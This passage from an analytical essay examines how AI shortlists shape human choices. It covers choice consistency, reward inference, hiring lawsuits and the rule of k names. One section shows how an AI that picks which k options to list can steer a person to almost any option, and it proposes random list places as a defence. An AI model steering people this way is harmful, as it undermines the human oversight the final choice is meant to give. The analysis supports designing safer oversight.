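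Path-independent lists, such as top-k and near-best lists, meet both conditions. An observer who knows that the programmer's lists are path independent can combine the two inferences to recover her complete ranking (c, b, a) without knowing the scores or the margin.

Inconsistent picks make this possible. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that picks that satisfy the weak axiom reveal nothing about preferences, because the person may have considered only the option they picked each time. The tenant whose AI uses a fixed bar chooses as if by the ranking Y, X, W, Z, but actually likes Z best. Nothing in those picks suggests that the AI had any influence, because the fixed-standard rule makes the combined choice consistent and so removes the contradictions that would have exposed the filter.

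An observer who knows that every list contains at least two options can work out the person's whole ranking from their choices between pairs, because when only two options are available, both make the list. Masatlioglu and colleagues call this result trivial but important. It applies to any top-k rule with k of at least two, but not necessarily to fixed-standard or near-best rules, which can produce lists with one option.

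### An AI that misreads the menu

In Kops and Tsakas's model, the AI makes the choice itself, possibly after misreading the menu, and a person wants to know whether the AI's ranking matches their own. To apply the model to shortlists, we have to reinterpret it, treating the misread menu as the shortlist and the AI's ranking as the person's. The mathematics carries over because in both cases the chooser applies one fixed ranking to a set of options that the observer can't see.

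Kops and Tsakas write I(A) for the AI's reading of menu A, and call I the *interpretation operator*. The AI picks the option in I(A) that it ranks highest. Their basic model requires the reading to be monotonic, so an option the AI picks from a small menu is still available to it when it reads a larger menu containing the small one. If it picks something else from the larger menu, it must rank the new pick above the old one.

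Kops and Tsakas prove that picks fit this model exactly when such comparisons never form a cycle, a condition they call *No Shifted Cycles*. The programmer's picks violate this condition. The programmer picks c when the fixes are b and c, but picks b when all three fixes are available, so b would have to rank above c. The programmer also picks b when it is the only fix and switches to c when c is added, so c would have to rank above b.

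The first half of that argument uses the same two picks as the argument from Lleras and colleagues' condition but reaches the opposite conclusion. The programmer prefers c to b if lists can only lose options when the menu grows, but b to c if they can only gain options. The picks from b alone and from the pair rule out the second assumption in this case, but an observer with less data could not choose between the two assumptions.

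Picks that fit the model usually reveal only part of the ranking. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples with three options, x, y and z, the recommendations show that the AI ranks x above y, but z could come anywhere. They note that an AI's recommendations may all agree with a person's preferences even when its underlying ranking does not. If developers later corrected how such an AI reads menus, its recommendations could get worse, because the misreading had kept the bad ranking from affecting them.

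A stronger condition, *double monotonicity*, solves this problem. It requires that I(A) is part of I(B) exactly when A is part of B. Kops and Tsakas show that the only misreadings it allows are relabellings, in which the AI consistently takes each option for another. For instance, it might read x as y, y as z, and z as x. If the ranking is x, y, z, the AI then picks something that isn't on the menu for four of the seven possible menus. Picks from one-option menus reveal the relabelling, and the remaining picks give the complete ranking. The condition doesn't help with real shortlists, though, because it includes monotonicity, which no list that narrows the menu can meet.

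### When any picks fit

The most important case for shortlists is when Kops and Tsakas drop monotonicity and require only that the reading is grounded, meaning it stays within the menu, as every shortlist does. They prove that any pattern of picks then fits the model, as long as each pick comes from its own menu, and that nothing about the ranking can be inferred from the picks.

Final choices alone are consistent with any ranking of the options. The shortlist I(A) may have contained only the option picked from A, which would then be the best in I(A) under every ranking. For example, a recruiter could make the same fifty hires whether she saw every applicant and hired her favourite each time, or the AI showed her only the applicant she would have ranked last each time. Masatlioglu and colleagues credit the philosopher Daniel Hausman with making the same point about people's attention in 2008.

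This result concerns what can be inferred without any assumptions, but economists who study real markets do make some. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* uses the probabilities with which consumers choose each product, whereas the theorems above use single picks. It proves that restrictions most researchers already place on those probabilities are enough to identify both what people prefer and what they consider. Earlier methods often needed a variable that affects attention but not preference, or the reverse. Such variables are hard to find; advertising, for instance, may affect preference as well as attention. But restrictions that are plausible for shoppers may not hold when an AI chooses a different list for each user, so they would need to be justified separately for that case.

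### How well these models fit real choices

Akgün and Gerasimou tested the rational shortlist method and both limited-attention models on the two experiments mentioned earlier, in which people chose among four knitted dresses or five knitted ponchos. A single ranking explained the choices of 195 of the 277 people in the first experiment and 169 of the 336 in the second, leaving 82 and 167 people whose choices needed another explanation.

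Checking the models in full generality takes a lot of computation, because even with only four options there are about 630 million ways to combine a ranking with a set of considered options for each menu. Akgün and Gerasimou used constraint programming, in which software uses the data to rule out combinations without trying them one by one. They also ran the models on 10,000 simulated people who chose at random, to see how easily each model fits choices with no pattern.

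| Model | Dresses: people fitted | Dresses: random choosers fitted | Ponchos: people fitted | Ponchos: random choosers fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational shortlist method | 5% | 1% | 10% | 0.3% |
| Attention filter | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| Competition filter | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |

The attention-filter model explained the choices of every remaining person in the poncho experiment, but it also explained those of every random chooser, so its perfect fit is not evidence for the model. One reason it fit everyone is that the experiment included no menus of three, so the model could assume any choices from those menus that made the rest fit. The rational shortlist method explained few people's choices, but it hardly ever explained random ones.

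A model can also fit a person's choices in too many ways to be useful. For the dresses, the attention-filter model allowed about 1,900 different explanations for the average person it fitted. Akgün and Gerasimou cut that average to eight by keeping only explanations in which the person considered as many options as possible, given the ranking. Their simpler approach, which treated the same people as following one ranking with an occasional mistake, left an average of only about 1.5 possible rankings per person.

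These people chose without an AI, so the experiments don't test whether the models describe AI shortlists. But they suggest that an observer who finds a few odd picks should consider ordinary mistakes before reconstructing a hidden filter. For example, a manager who hires b instead of d might have misread an application.

### When the lists are on record

Unlike a person's attention, an AI's shortlist can be stored on a computer. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest eye-tracking and online tracking as ways to find out what people considered, and a log of shortlists does the same more cheaply. If the log shows that the programmer picked b from a list of a and b, and c from a list of b and c, an observer can infer that she ranks c above b and b above a, without a theory of how the AI made the lists.

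The record also separates the person from the AI, because the picks show the person's preferences among the options listed and the lists are evidence about the AI. If applicant a withdraws and the top-2 list changes from a and b to b and c, the observer learns that the AI ranks c above applicant d, whoever the manager hires.

A log records what was on the screen, which may be more than the person read, and it doesn't record her judgement of anything the AI left out. When the manager picks b from the list of a and b, we learn that she prefers b to a, but not where she would rank c or d.

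### Training on comparisons

Developers use picks of this kind to train AI systems. In a common method, a model produces two outputs and a person picks the better one, so each comparison is a pick from a strict list of two made by an AI. A second model, the reward model, learns to score outputs in a way that fits these picks, and the developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high scores.

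The usual link between scores and picks is the *Bradley–Terry* formula. If r(x) is the score of output x, the probability that the person picks x over y is

P(x over y) = exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))

When the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either output. If x scores one point more than y, the person picks x 73 percent of the time, and if it scores two points more, 88 percent. For a longer list, the numerator stays the same and the denominator sums exp(r) over every output on the list.

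It follows that the odds of choosing x over y depend only on r(x) − r(y), whatever else is on the list. This assumption, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, lets a training process put comparisons from thousands of lists on one scale. The diner who switched from salmon to steak on hearing about the frog's legs violated it. When people choose this way, an output's score depends partly on which alternatives the AI listed with it.

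In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) note that decades of experiments contradict such assumptions. They propose a two-stage model of how a person compares two options. The person first simplifies each feature, for instance by considering only whether a patient has any dependents, and then combines the simplified features, perhaps with the Bradley–Terry formula. Their models predicted people's choices about which patient should receive a kidney at least as well as earlier models did. But the first stage filters information about the options without removing either option, so it doesn't address how a missing option affects the inference.

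In a standard comparison, the training data includes both outputs, so it contains the full list the person chose from. The choice shows which of the two the person prefers, but gives no information about better outputs that the model never wrote. The risk of misreading a choice is greater when developers train on picks from ordinary use and the record contains only the final choice.

Suppose a training process uses the manager's decision to hire b to compare two possible sets of scores for her. In the true set, d scores 3, c scores 2, b scores 1 and a scores 0. In the false set, b scores 3, a scores 2, c scores 1 and d scores 0. If the process correctly models her as choosing between only a and b, the hire is not evidence for either set, because b leads a by one point in both. If it models her as choosing from all four, the probability of hiring b is 9 percent under the true scores and 64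 percent under the false ones. Starting from even odds, the process then assigns the false scores a probability of 88 percent after one hire and 98 percent after a second hire like it.

### Assuming the wrong options

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, were early to study this error. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one, and a robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging. They also ran simulations in which a robot had to cross a grid containing lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person had chosen from a different set. Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the true set.

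For AI shortlists, the robot's assumed set corresponds to the full menu and the person's real set to the shortlist. The robot gained an average of 0.04 points by assuming a larger set when the person's set contained the best option, but lost an average of 0.23 when the best option was missing. Assuming the full menu was therefore harmful when the person's favourite was missing from the list, which is also when a shortlist changes the outcome.

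The worst results came when the two sets partly overlapped and only the robot's contained the best option. The loss then averaged 2.06 and reached almost 25. In the extreme case, the person's pick was the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. A developer could make this mistake with a coding agent whose possible programs nobody can list, by running the agent again and treating the new programs as ones the user had rejected.

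The simulations included only 24 cases of each kind, and a few extreme cases account for most of the average loss in the worst group. The median loss was zero for every kind of error. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the sets at random, whereas an AI leaves out options according to its own ranking. Random omissions might cancel out over many picks, but systematic ones would push the inferred scores in the same direction each time.

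Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should err towards assuming a larger set of options, or check its assumption with the person. When the shortlist is hidden, the first suggestion can backfire, as the hiring example shows, because it means assuming that the person chose from the full menu. If developers then used the false scores to train the next version of the AI, it would rank applicants like d last, and the manager would again have no chance to pick them.

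## Whether a choice process used for oversight should be consistent

Several common shortlisting rules make the combined choice inconsistent even when the person and the AI each have a fixed ranking. Designers could prevent this with fixed standards or grades, but those have drawbacks, so whether to use them depends on how much harm the inconsistency does. The best-known argument that it does harm is about losing money.

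### Paying to go in circles

In the example of the three fixes, the programmer and the coding agent together pick b over a, c over b, and a over c. Suppose fix a is running and a contractor charges £5 to replace one fix with another. The contractor offers b and then c, and the pair accepts each time. When the contractor then offers a, the agent hides c because it scores 0.30 less than a, so the pair goes back to a. The pair has now paid £15 to end up with the fix it started with, and the contractor can repeat the cycle.

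Philosophers call this a *money pump*. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such pumps to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. The argument assumes that the fee is too small to change any of the picks, that someone could make the offers in this order, and that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something you could have kept for free. The first assumption is easy to meet here. The agent's lists stay the same as long as £5 is worth no more than 0.05 points on its scale, and the programmer only has to think each gain in readability is worth £5.

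If the pair knows all the offers in advance, the pump stops early. They can see that moving from b to c would only take them back to a, so they pay once and stay with b. Gustafsson therefore changes the offers so that the contractor first asks for £5 to leave a in place and go away. If the pair refuses, the contractor offers to replace a with c for free. If they refuse again, the contractor offers to replace a with b for free.

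The pair can work backwards from the last offer, where they would take b over a. The second offer is therefore a choice between c and b, and they would take c. The first offer is then a choice between paying £5 for a and ending up with c. The agent lists only a, so the programmer can't choose c, despite liking it best. The pair pay £5 for a, although they could have kept it for nothing by refusing all three offers.

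Gustafsson thinks that whether you are rational shouldn't depend on the situation you happen to be in, and doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a contractor. That is a reasonable view of rationality, but a designer deciding whether to add a safeguard also has to consider how likely such exploitation is. Nobody can money-pump people through a decision they make only once, such as whom to hire. The risk is more serious if an AI agent and its user renew contracts every month and the seller decides what to offer next. Neither the programmer nor the agent has cyclic preferences, so the argument gives a reason to fix the procedure that combines their rankings but doesn't show that either of them is irrational.

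### Who sets the batches

When a person picks within batches, whoever arranges the batches has some power over the result. With the three fixes, someone who knew the agent's scores and the programmer's tastes could make any fix win. The power is smaller with the four applicants, where an administrator who divided them into two batches could get c hired instead of d, but couldn't get a or b hired.

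This counts against inconsistency only if somebody controls the batches. An easier remedy than making the whole process consistent is to use a top-k or near-best rule, let the AI do all the batching, and have the person pick once at the end. Making the process consistent also may not limit anyone's power over what goes on the list in the first place.

### Choosing from everything seen so far

The pumps rely on the pair ignoring what they gave up earlier. Gustafsson assumes *decision-tree separability*, meaning that only the options still available should affect a choice. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that this is very restrictive. A programmer who remembers that *a* was running an hour ago might refuse to pay for its return.

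One way to build in a memory is to record every option and choose again from the whole record whenever a new one arrives. In the contractor's original scheme, b arrives first, and the pair picks it over a. When c arrives, they choose from all three. The agent lists a and b, and the programmer keeps b. The offer to go back to a adds no new option to the record, so the process settles on b after one £5 fee.

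Once all three fixes are on record, the pick is b whatever order they arrived in, so nobody can control the final result by arranging the comparisons. The pick can change only when a new option arrives, so with n options the pair pays at most n − 1 fees. They can still waste money. If b is running and c arrives before a, they switch to c and then, when a arrives, back to b, paying £10 for the fix they already had.

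The process has to store options that the person passed over. In that last case, if it had kept only the current pick, c, a would have won when it arrived. If options only arrive, the agent can store just the current shortlist, because near-best lists are path independent and so a fix that has dropped off the list never returns. If options can also leave, the agent has to store the other options too, because c comes back within the margin when someone rules out a.

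Departures also cause a problem that more memory won't solve. Suppose the pair has settled on b, and then someone rules out a. If the agent deletes a from the record, the new list is b and c, and the programmer switches to c, which is the same inconsistency as before. If the agent keeps a as a benchmark, the programmer stays with b, but the agent is hiding c, her favourite, because it falls short of a fix that nobody can use. The best flat or applicant seen so far may also have gone to someone else. The repair therefore suits software, where old versions are easy to keep, much better than it suits hiring.

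### Prediction and audit

A consistent process is easier to predict. Ten options form 1,013 menus of two or more. If the process follows a single ranking, its picks from the 45 pairs determine its picks from all the larger menus. Otherwise, an auditor who has seen every pair can still mispredict the picks from larger menus, as with applicant d, who won every pair but didn't get the job.

However, an inconsistent process can be completely predictable. In the example of the fixes, anyone who knows the agent's scores, the margin and the programmer's ranking can calculate every pick. Consistency matters to an auditor who lacks that information and has to extrapolate from past picks. An auditor who wants to know how far the AI influenced the result needs a log of the shortlists instead, because consistency doesn't help with that.

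### When the menu carries information

Some reversals are sensible because the options on a shortlist can inform the person choosing. The diner who switched from salmon to steak on hearing about the frog's legs had learned something about the kitchen. Similarly, suppose a coding agent offers a quick way and a slow way to move a database, and the programmer picks the quick one. If the agent had also offered to make a full backup first, she might have realised that the move could lose data and picked the slow one. Those two picks would break contraction consistency, though both are reasonable given what she knew each time.

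A menu can also change what it means to choose an option. In an example that Gustafsson discusses, you prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But you prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down mountaineering to stay at home would make you a coward.

Cases like these led Sen to call the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused". In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) accept that outside norms matter and propose a version of rational choice conditional on them. Gustafsson instead describes the outcomes more fully. Staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from simply staying at home, so the same option no longer appears in both comparisons. But if people could redescribe outcomes however they liked, no series of choices would count as inconsistent. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes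 outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference.

A practical test for shortlists is to remove the option but keep the information. A diner who hears that the frog's legs have sold out tonight still has a reason to order the steak. A programmer who knows that the move could lose data still has a reason to choose the slow method if the backup is unavailable. But when applicant a withdraws and the manager hires c instead of b, she does so because c is now on her list, not because of anything about a. Menu information justifies many human reversals, but not the ones that top-k and near-best rules produce on their own.

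### Consistency with nobody in charge

A choice process can pass every test of consistency while the person contributes nothing. A manager who hires the first name on every list without reading the rest is perfectly consistent, and so is an AI that always picks the option with the highest score. If developers treated consistency as a target, the easiest way to reach it would be to cut the shortlist to one option.

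A fixed-standard rule leaves the person a real choice and is still consistent, but only by letting the AI's bar affect the result. The tenant, for example, lost their favourite, flat Z, because it fell below the bar. One defence of the rule is that people can see the bar and argue about it, and sometimes it is their own. If a hospital requires surgeons to have a licence, an AI that hides unlicensed applicants is carrying out the hospital's policy. This defence is weaker when the AI also produces the scores. Letting the tenant lower the bar from 75 to 60 would bring Z back, but the tenant would have to know that Z existed and had scored 64.

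### Leaving hard choices to a person

All these rules assume that the AI can put a number on every option. It could instead make only the comparisons it can justify, list every option that no other option beats, and let the person choose from that list. Its preferences would then be *incomplete*, because for some pairs it would neither prefer one option to the other nor be indifferent between them.

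*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) gives a test for telling such a gap from indifference. In its example, you are choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If the two were exactly equal for you, making Lisbon slightly better, say by taking £5 off the fare, would make you prefer it. If you still have no preference, they weren't equal.

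The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that options like these are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable and similar in value, but neither is better and they aren't equal. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that parity needs to be added as a fourth relation to the usual three of better, worse and equal. In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), she argues that machines should recognise such choices, which she calls hard choices, and bring a person in.

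Chang's argument depends on what people do in hard choices, where the options are on a par. She thinks that when you are uncertain, or can't compare the options at all, nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin. In a hard choice, she says, how the options compare never makes it permissible to flip a coin. People can instead *commit*. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her example of someone who could share a life with Tom, Dick or Harry. Committing to Harry makes him the best partner for that person, although he was only on a par with the others before. The person could also drift into a relationship with Harry without committing. Because commitments shape what people value afterwards, Chang argues that a machine can't replace them by predicting them. If the person never actually commits, the machine's values and the person's will diverge.

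Chang is leading a project to build this into software. *The Parity Model*, from the Oxford Faculty of Law, describes a recruitment system that would flag a hard choice to the hiring committee. The committee would then clarify which values matter most, which would shape both the decision and the algorithm. The project lasts one year and uses toy models, so it can't show whether the approach works in a real hiring process.

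If Chang is right, designers shouldn't demand consistency over time. A committee that decides in March to value teaching above research may reverse a choice it made in February, and a test that pools the two months would count the reversal as a fault. But a coin flip does seem able to settle some hard choices. Wang thinks that picking arbitrarily is entirely appropriate when choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona, but often not in cases like that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. The case for involving a person seems to depend more on the stakes than on whether the options are on a par.

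Wang also points out that choosing between unbeaten options can be easy. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be unbeaten, since each is better in some respect, yet nobody finds that choice hard. Listing the unbeaten options is still useful. In a study Wang describes, researchers simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers and compared them on total deaths, regional inequality and other measures. They ruled out every policy that another beat and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

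These lists can be very long, however. Suppose 600 applicants are scored on several criteria, and the scores on each criterion are unrelated to the scores on the others. On average, about 7 applicants are unbeaten with two criteria, 25 with three, and 122 with five. To shorten the list, the AI has to make some trade-offs itself.

Wang suggests giving the AI several scoring models with slightly different weights. If the same option scores best on every model, the AI prefers it, and if the models disagree, the choice is hard. The models resemble the panel of rankings behind any path-independent shortlist, except that each one represents a reasonable way of weighing the criteria. Wang hasn't tested the idea, and warns that handing every hard choice to a human would be dangerous in a self-driving car, where there may be many such choices and no time to ask.

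If the AI lists the unbeaten options, the combined choice is consistent as long as the person agrees with every comparison the AI makes, because the person's favourite is then always on the list. The cycle among the three fixes arose because the agent ranked a above c and the programmer ranked c above a. When the two agree, the person's choice only fills gaps by settling pairs the AI left unranked. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reports that many decision theorists think rational preferences needn't be complete, as long as there is a coherent way to fill the gaps.

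### Whether anyone can exploit the gaps

Thornley (2023) notes in *There are no coherence theorems* that Chang herself suggested a money pump for incomplete preferences in 1997. Thornley's example of a gap is the one between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent that has the egg could swap it for the album, which it doesn't regard as worse. It could then pay a dollar to swap back, because losing a dollar is too little to make the egg worse than the album. It would end up with the egg it started with and one dollar less.

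Nothing forces the agent to make either swap, and Gustafsson agrees that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent might stop at the album. A cautious agent would refuse the first swap, which could leave it worse off and can't bring it anything it prefers to the egg. But Gustafsson then designs a pump that exploits this caution. The agent has the egg and receives up to four offers, and accepting any of them ends the series:

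1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

At offer 4, the agent might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave it with the album minus a dollar, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the album, so it would take the album. At offer 2, it might choose either the egg minus two dollars or the album. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave it with the egg minus two dollars, and couldn't lead to anything it prefers to the egg minus one dollar. So it pays the dollar at offer 1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

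Thornley replies that the agent only needs a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. If it has refused to pay one dollar for the egg, it won't later pay two, and if it has refused the album, it won't later take the album minus a dollar. Refusing is then safe, because the agent either keeps what it has or swaps it for the album. Thornley shows that if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what offers are coming, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

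Gustafsson's premise of separability rules this policy out, because it implies that options an agent has turned down should not affect its later choices. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, a paper on a different problem, Doody also counts agents with incomplete preferences as vulnerable to money pumps. Thornley, in a comment on the forum post *Why Not Subagents?*, attributes the vulnerability to rules that consider each trade in isolation. Thornley's reply seems sufficient for designers, because they can program an agent to remember what it turned down, whether or not a theory of rationality would require that.

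*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) gives a formal version of the policy. A commenter objected that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen answered that the agent might pick differently if it faced the original choice again, so its first pick doesn't reveal a complete ranking.

Thornley's policy would also stop the contractor's original scheme with the three fixes. After giving up a for b, the pair would refuse c, because they pick a over c. Unlike choosing from everything seen so far, the policy works even if a is no longer available. But the result depends on which fix is running first. If it is b, they move to c and stay there, and if it is c, they move to a. The policy's guarantee doesn't cover the pair either, since their combined preferences form a cycle.

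### Which conditions matter for which purpose

An agent that makes repeated purchases with its user mainly needs to avoid cycles, and a record of refused offers may be enough to prevent serious losses. If options arrive over several weeks, or different teams sort them, the result shouldn't depend on the order. Under top-k and near-best rules, picking only once, at the end, achieves this as long as the options stay available.

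Contraction consistency matters in hiring for a different reason. If a withdraws and the manager then hires c, applicant b loses a job they would otherwise have got, and it would be hard to give b a good reason. Expansion consistency protects an applicant like d, who would beat each rival one at a time. A near-best rule protects d and a top-k rule doesn't, which is a point in favour of near-best rules even though they can produce cycles.

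None of these conditions helps to establish that a person is in charge, which requires the outcome to depend on what the person wants. When the top-2 rule reduces the four applicants to a and b, neither a manager who likes c best nor one who likes d best can hire the person they want.

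## How the contents and order of the list steer the choice

When a strict list leaves an applicant out, the AI's decision about that applicant is final. If the AI lists ten of 600 applicants for a recruiter to choose from, no human judges the other 590. Courts in Europe and the United States have started to consider whether software that sorts people in this way is making decisions about them.

### Exclusion in law

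The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as a decision in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. When she asked for the data behind her score, SCHUFA cited trade secrecy and described its methods only in broad terms. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

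The court held that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. Under a narrower reading, the agency would have owed no explanation because the decision was the bank's, and the bank generally couldn't have explained how the score was calculated. The ruling makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

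The judgment concerns credit scores, not shortlists, but its reasoning seems to fit a strict list even better, because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, while leaving someone off a strict list always leads to rejection. Whether it also fits an advisory list presumably depends on how often recruiters look beyond the list.

In the United States, the main case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and every employer turned him down. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in May 2025 by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed him to notify other applicants aged 40 and over so that they could join his age discrimination claim. Workday had argued that it doesn't recommend applicants or screen them out. One of its tools rates how well an applicant's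 skills match the job, from "strong" to "low", and employers can turn it off. The court answered that Mobley's claim rests on the software's participation in the decision, which is broader than automatic rejection.

In June 2026 the same judge let further claims proceed, including one that the software treats gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology considers only qualifications and makes no hiring decisions. The judge then refused an immediate appeal on the age claim, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated.

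A newer lawsuit relies on consumer-reporting law rather than discrimination law. Two applicants argue that Eightfold, which sells employers a tool for ranking candidates, is in effect compiling consumer reports and must follow the law on them. According to the complaint, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), applicants get no chance to correct mistakes in these reports. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that a judge heard arguments in August 2026 but had not ruled by the time of writing. It also reports that since January 2026 Illinois employers have had to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, and that Colorado's notice and disclosure rules take effect in January 2027. Notice helps applicants bring a challenge but does not itself change who is on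 the shortlist.

### How much the list-maker can secure

The lawsuits are about unfair treatment of particular groups. One can also ask, for any menu, how much of the outcome the list-maker controls.

Suppose the AI has a person's ranking of all n options on the menu and must show them only k of them. The person always picks their favourite from the list. To get them to pick a particular option, the target, the AI can list it with k − 1 options they rank lower.

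This works whenever the person ranks at least k − 1 options below the target. An option in position j has n − j options below it, so the AI can secure it if

n − j ≥ k − 1, or equivalently j ≤ n − k + 1

By choosing which k options to list, the AI can lead the person to pick any option except their k − 1 least preferred, because any list of k options that includes one of those also includes something the person prefers to it.

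With 100 options and a list of five, the AI can get the person to choose any of their top 96. The person's right to make the final choice protects them only from their four least favourite options.

| Options on the menu | Options on the list | What the AI can secure |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | any of the top 99 |
| 100 | 5 | any of the top 96 |
| 100 | 20 | any of the top 81 |
| 100 | 50 | any of the top 51 |
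| 600 | 10 | any of the top 591 |

Longer lists help only slowly, since each extra place reduces the number of options the AI can leave out by just one. To guarantee that a person ends up with one of their top ten out of 100 options, the list would have to show 91 options.

An AI can get a tenant to choose the flat they rank 60th by showing them only the flats they rank 60th to 64th. The five would be about equally appealing, so the tenant would have a real comparison to make. The list doesn't have to look suspicious, and the tenant might conclude that this is what the market has to offer. The AI doesn't have to lie, although it could also make the 60th flat look better than it is.

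The AI does need to know k − 1 options that the person likes less than the target, but it needn't know their whole ranking. If it knows nothing about the person and fills the other four places at random, a target that the person ranks 20th out of 100 wins 42 percent of the time, and one they rank 50th wins only 6 percent of the time. An assistant that has worked with someone for years is therefore in a much better position to steer them than one that is new to them.

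The result describes what a list-maker could do to steer the choice. Most don't intend to, but an AI with faulty scores can produce the same list by accident, and the person is no better protected from it than from a deliberate one.

### Filling some places at random

One remedy is to let the AI fill only some of the places. Suppose a lottery draws four of the 100 options, and the AI then fills the fifth place with any option. The person will get an option at least as good as the best of the four random ones, because they can always pick that one.

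The best of four options drawn at random from 100 is, on average, about the person's 20th choice. If all 100 options are listed in the person's order of preference, the four random options divide the other 96 into five groups, with one above the best random option, three in between, and one below the worst. Each group has the same average size, 96/5 = 19.2. The best random option comes just after the first group, so its expected rank is 20.2, or 101/5. In general, the best of m random options out of n has an expected rank of (n + 1)/(m + 1).

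The AI keeps some influence over the choice, even if it sees the draw before filling its own place. If the best random option is the person's 20th choice, the AI can secure any of the top 19 by adding it to the list, or leave the person with the 20th by adding something worse. The AI can therefore choose among 20 outcomes instead of the previous 96, and all 20 are fairly good for the person.

The first random place helps the person most. If a hostile AI fills all five places, the best option on the list ranks 96th. If one place is filled at random and the AI fills the other four, the expected rank of the best option improves to about 50. A second random place improves it to about 34, a third to about 25, and a fourth to about 20. These are averages, and even with four random places, there is a 6 percent chance that all four random options come from the bottom half of the menu.

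This protection can make the list less useful when the AI is honest but unsure what the person wants, as a real AI often will be, because it could have used the other four places for its next-best guesses. An AI that knows exactly what the person wants needs only one place to include their favourite, so it loses nothing. A designer who trusts the AI's motives more than its accuracy may do better with fewer random places.

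Random places also help little when good options are rare. If only three of 600 applicants can do the job, nine random places have about a 4 percent chance of including any of them. The best of the nine would still be in the top tenth or so of applicants on average, but most of that top tenth can't do the job.

A lottery gives each of the 100 options at least a 4 percent chance of appearing on the list, and it gives an auditor a fair sample of what the AI would have left out. But the lottery needs a set of options to draw from. For a coding agent, that set is every program it could have written, and if a developer fills the extra places by running the agent again, the agent still determines what goes in them. A different model or a colleague's own attempt would be a better source.

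### The rule of k names

People have long shared power in this way. Economists call the method the *rule of k names*, and Barberà and Coelho (2010) analysed it in *On the rule of K names*. A committee votes to choose k candidates from a larger set, and someone outside the committee then appoints one of them. Many countries still use variants of the rule.

Some American states appoint judges this way. In Missouri, a commission sends the governor three names, and the governor must appoint one of them, which makes the list strict. The Catholic Church uses a similar method for bishops. According to the National Catholic Reporter, the bishops of a province meet every three years to list priests who might make good bishops, and they send the list to the nuncio, the pope's representative in their country. When a post opens, the nuncio usually sends three names to Rome. This list is advisory, because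 the pope can appoint somebody else.

*Balancing the power to appoint officers*, another paper by Barberà and Coelho, points out that a full description of the rule has to include how the proposers choose the names on the list, not just how many names there are. Likewise, "the AI proposes five plans and a human picks one" is an incomplete description of an AI design. If one model writes all five plans, it has the power described above. If five models each nominate one plan, a single honest model with accurate information about the person's preferences can put that person's favourite on the list, whatever the other four nominate.

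When the list is short, whoever writes it often has more influence over the outcome than whoever chooses from it. Suppose an AI and a person rank 100 options in exactly opposite orders. If the AI lists its top five and the person chooses from them, the person's best available option is their 96th choice and the AI's fifth. If they swap roles, the AI chooses from the person's top five, and the person gets their fifth choice instead of their 96th.

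In *On the advantages and disadvantages of being the first mover* (2018), Barberà and Coelho show that two parties can't always agree in advance on who proposes and who chooses so that each gets the role they prefer. In the example above, both parties would want to propose if the list had five options. With a list of 50, the proposer gets their 50th choice and the chooser their 51st, so the roles are almost equal. If the two rankings are identical, the roles don't matter, because the shared favourite wins either way.

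The case for having an AI propose options and a person choose among them depends heavily on how closely their aims agree. The person loses little by letting the AI write the list if their aims agree, but when they disagree, the final choice gives the person little control unless the list is very long or someone else fills part of it.

### The option of refusing the list

Being able to refuse the whole list helps a person, but how much it helps depends on what happens when they refuse. Political scientists study this as *agenda control*, the power to decide which proposals come to a vote. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled an official who wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget to voters. If the voters reject it, the budget goes to a fixed fallback level.

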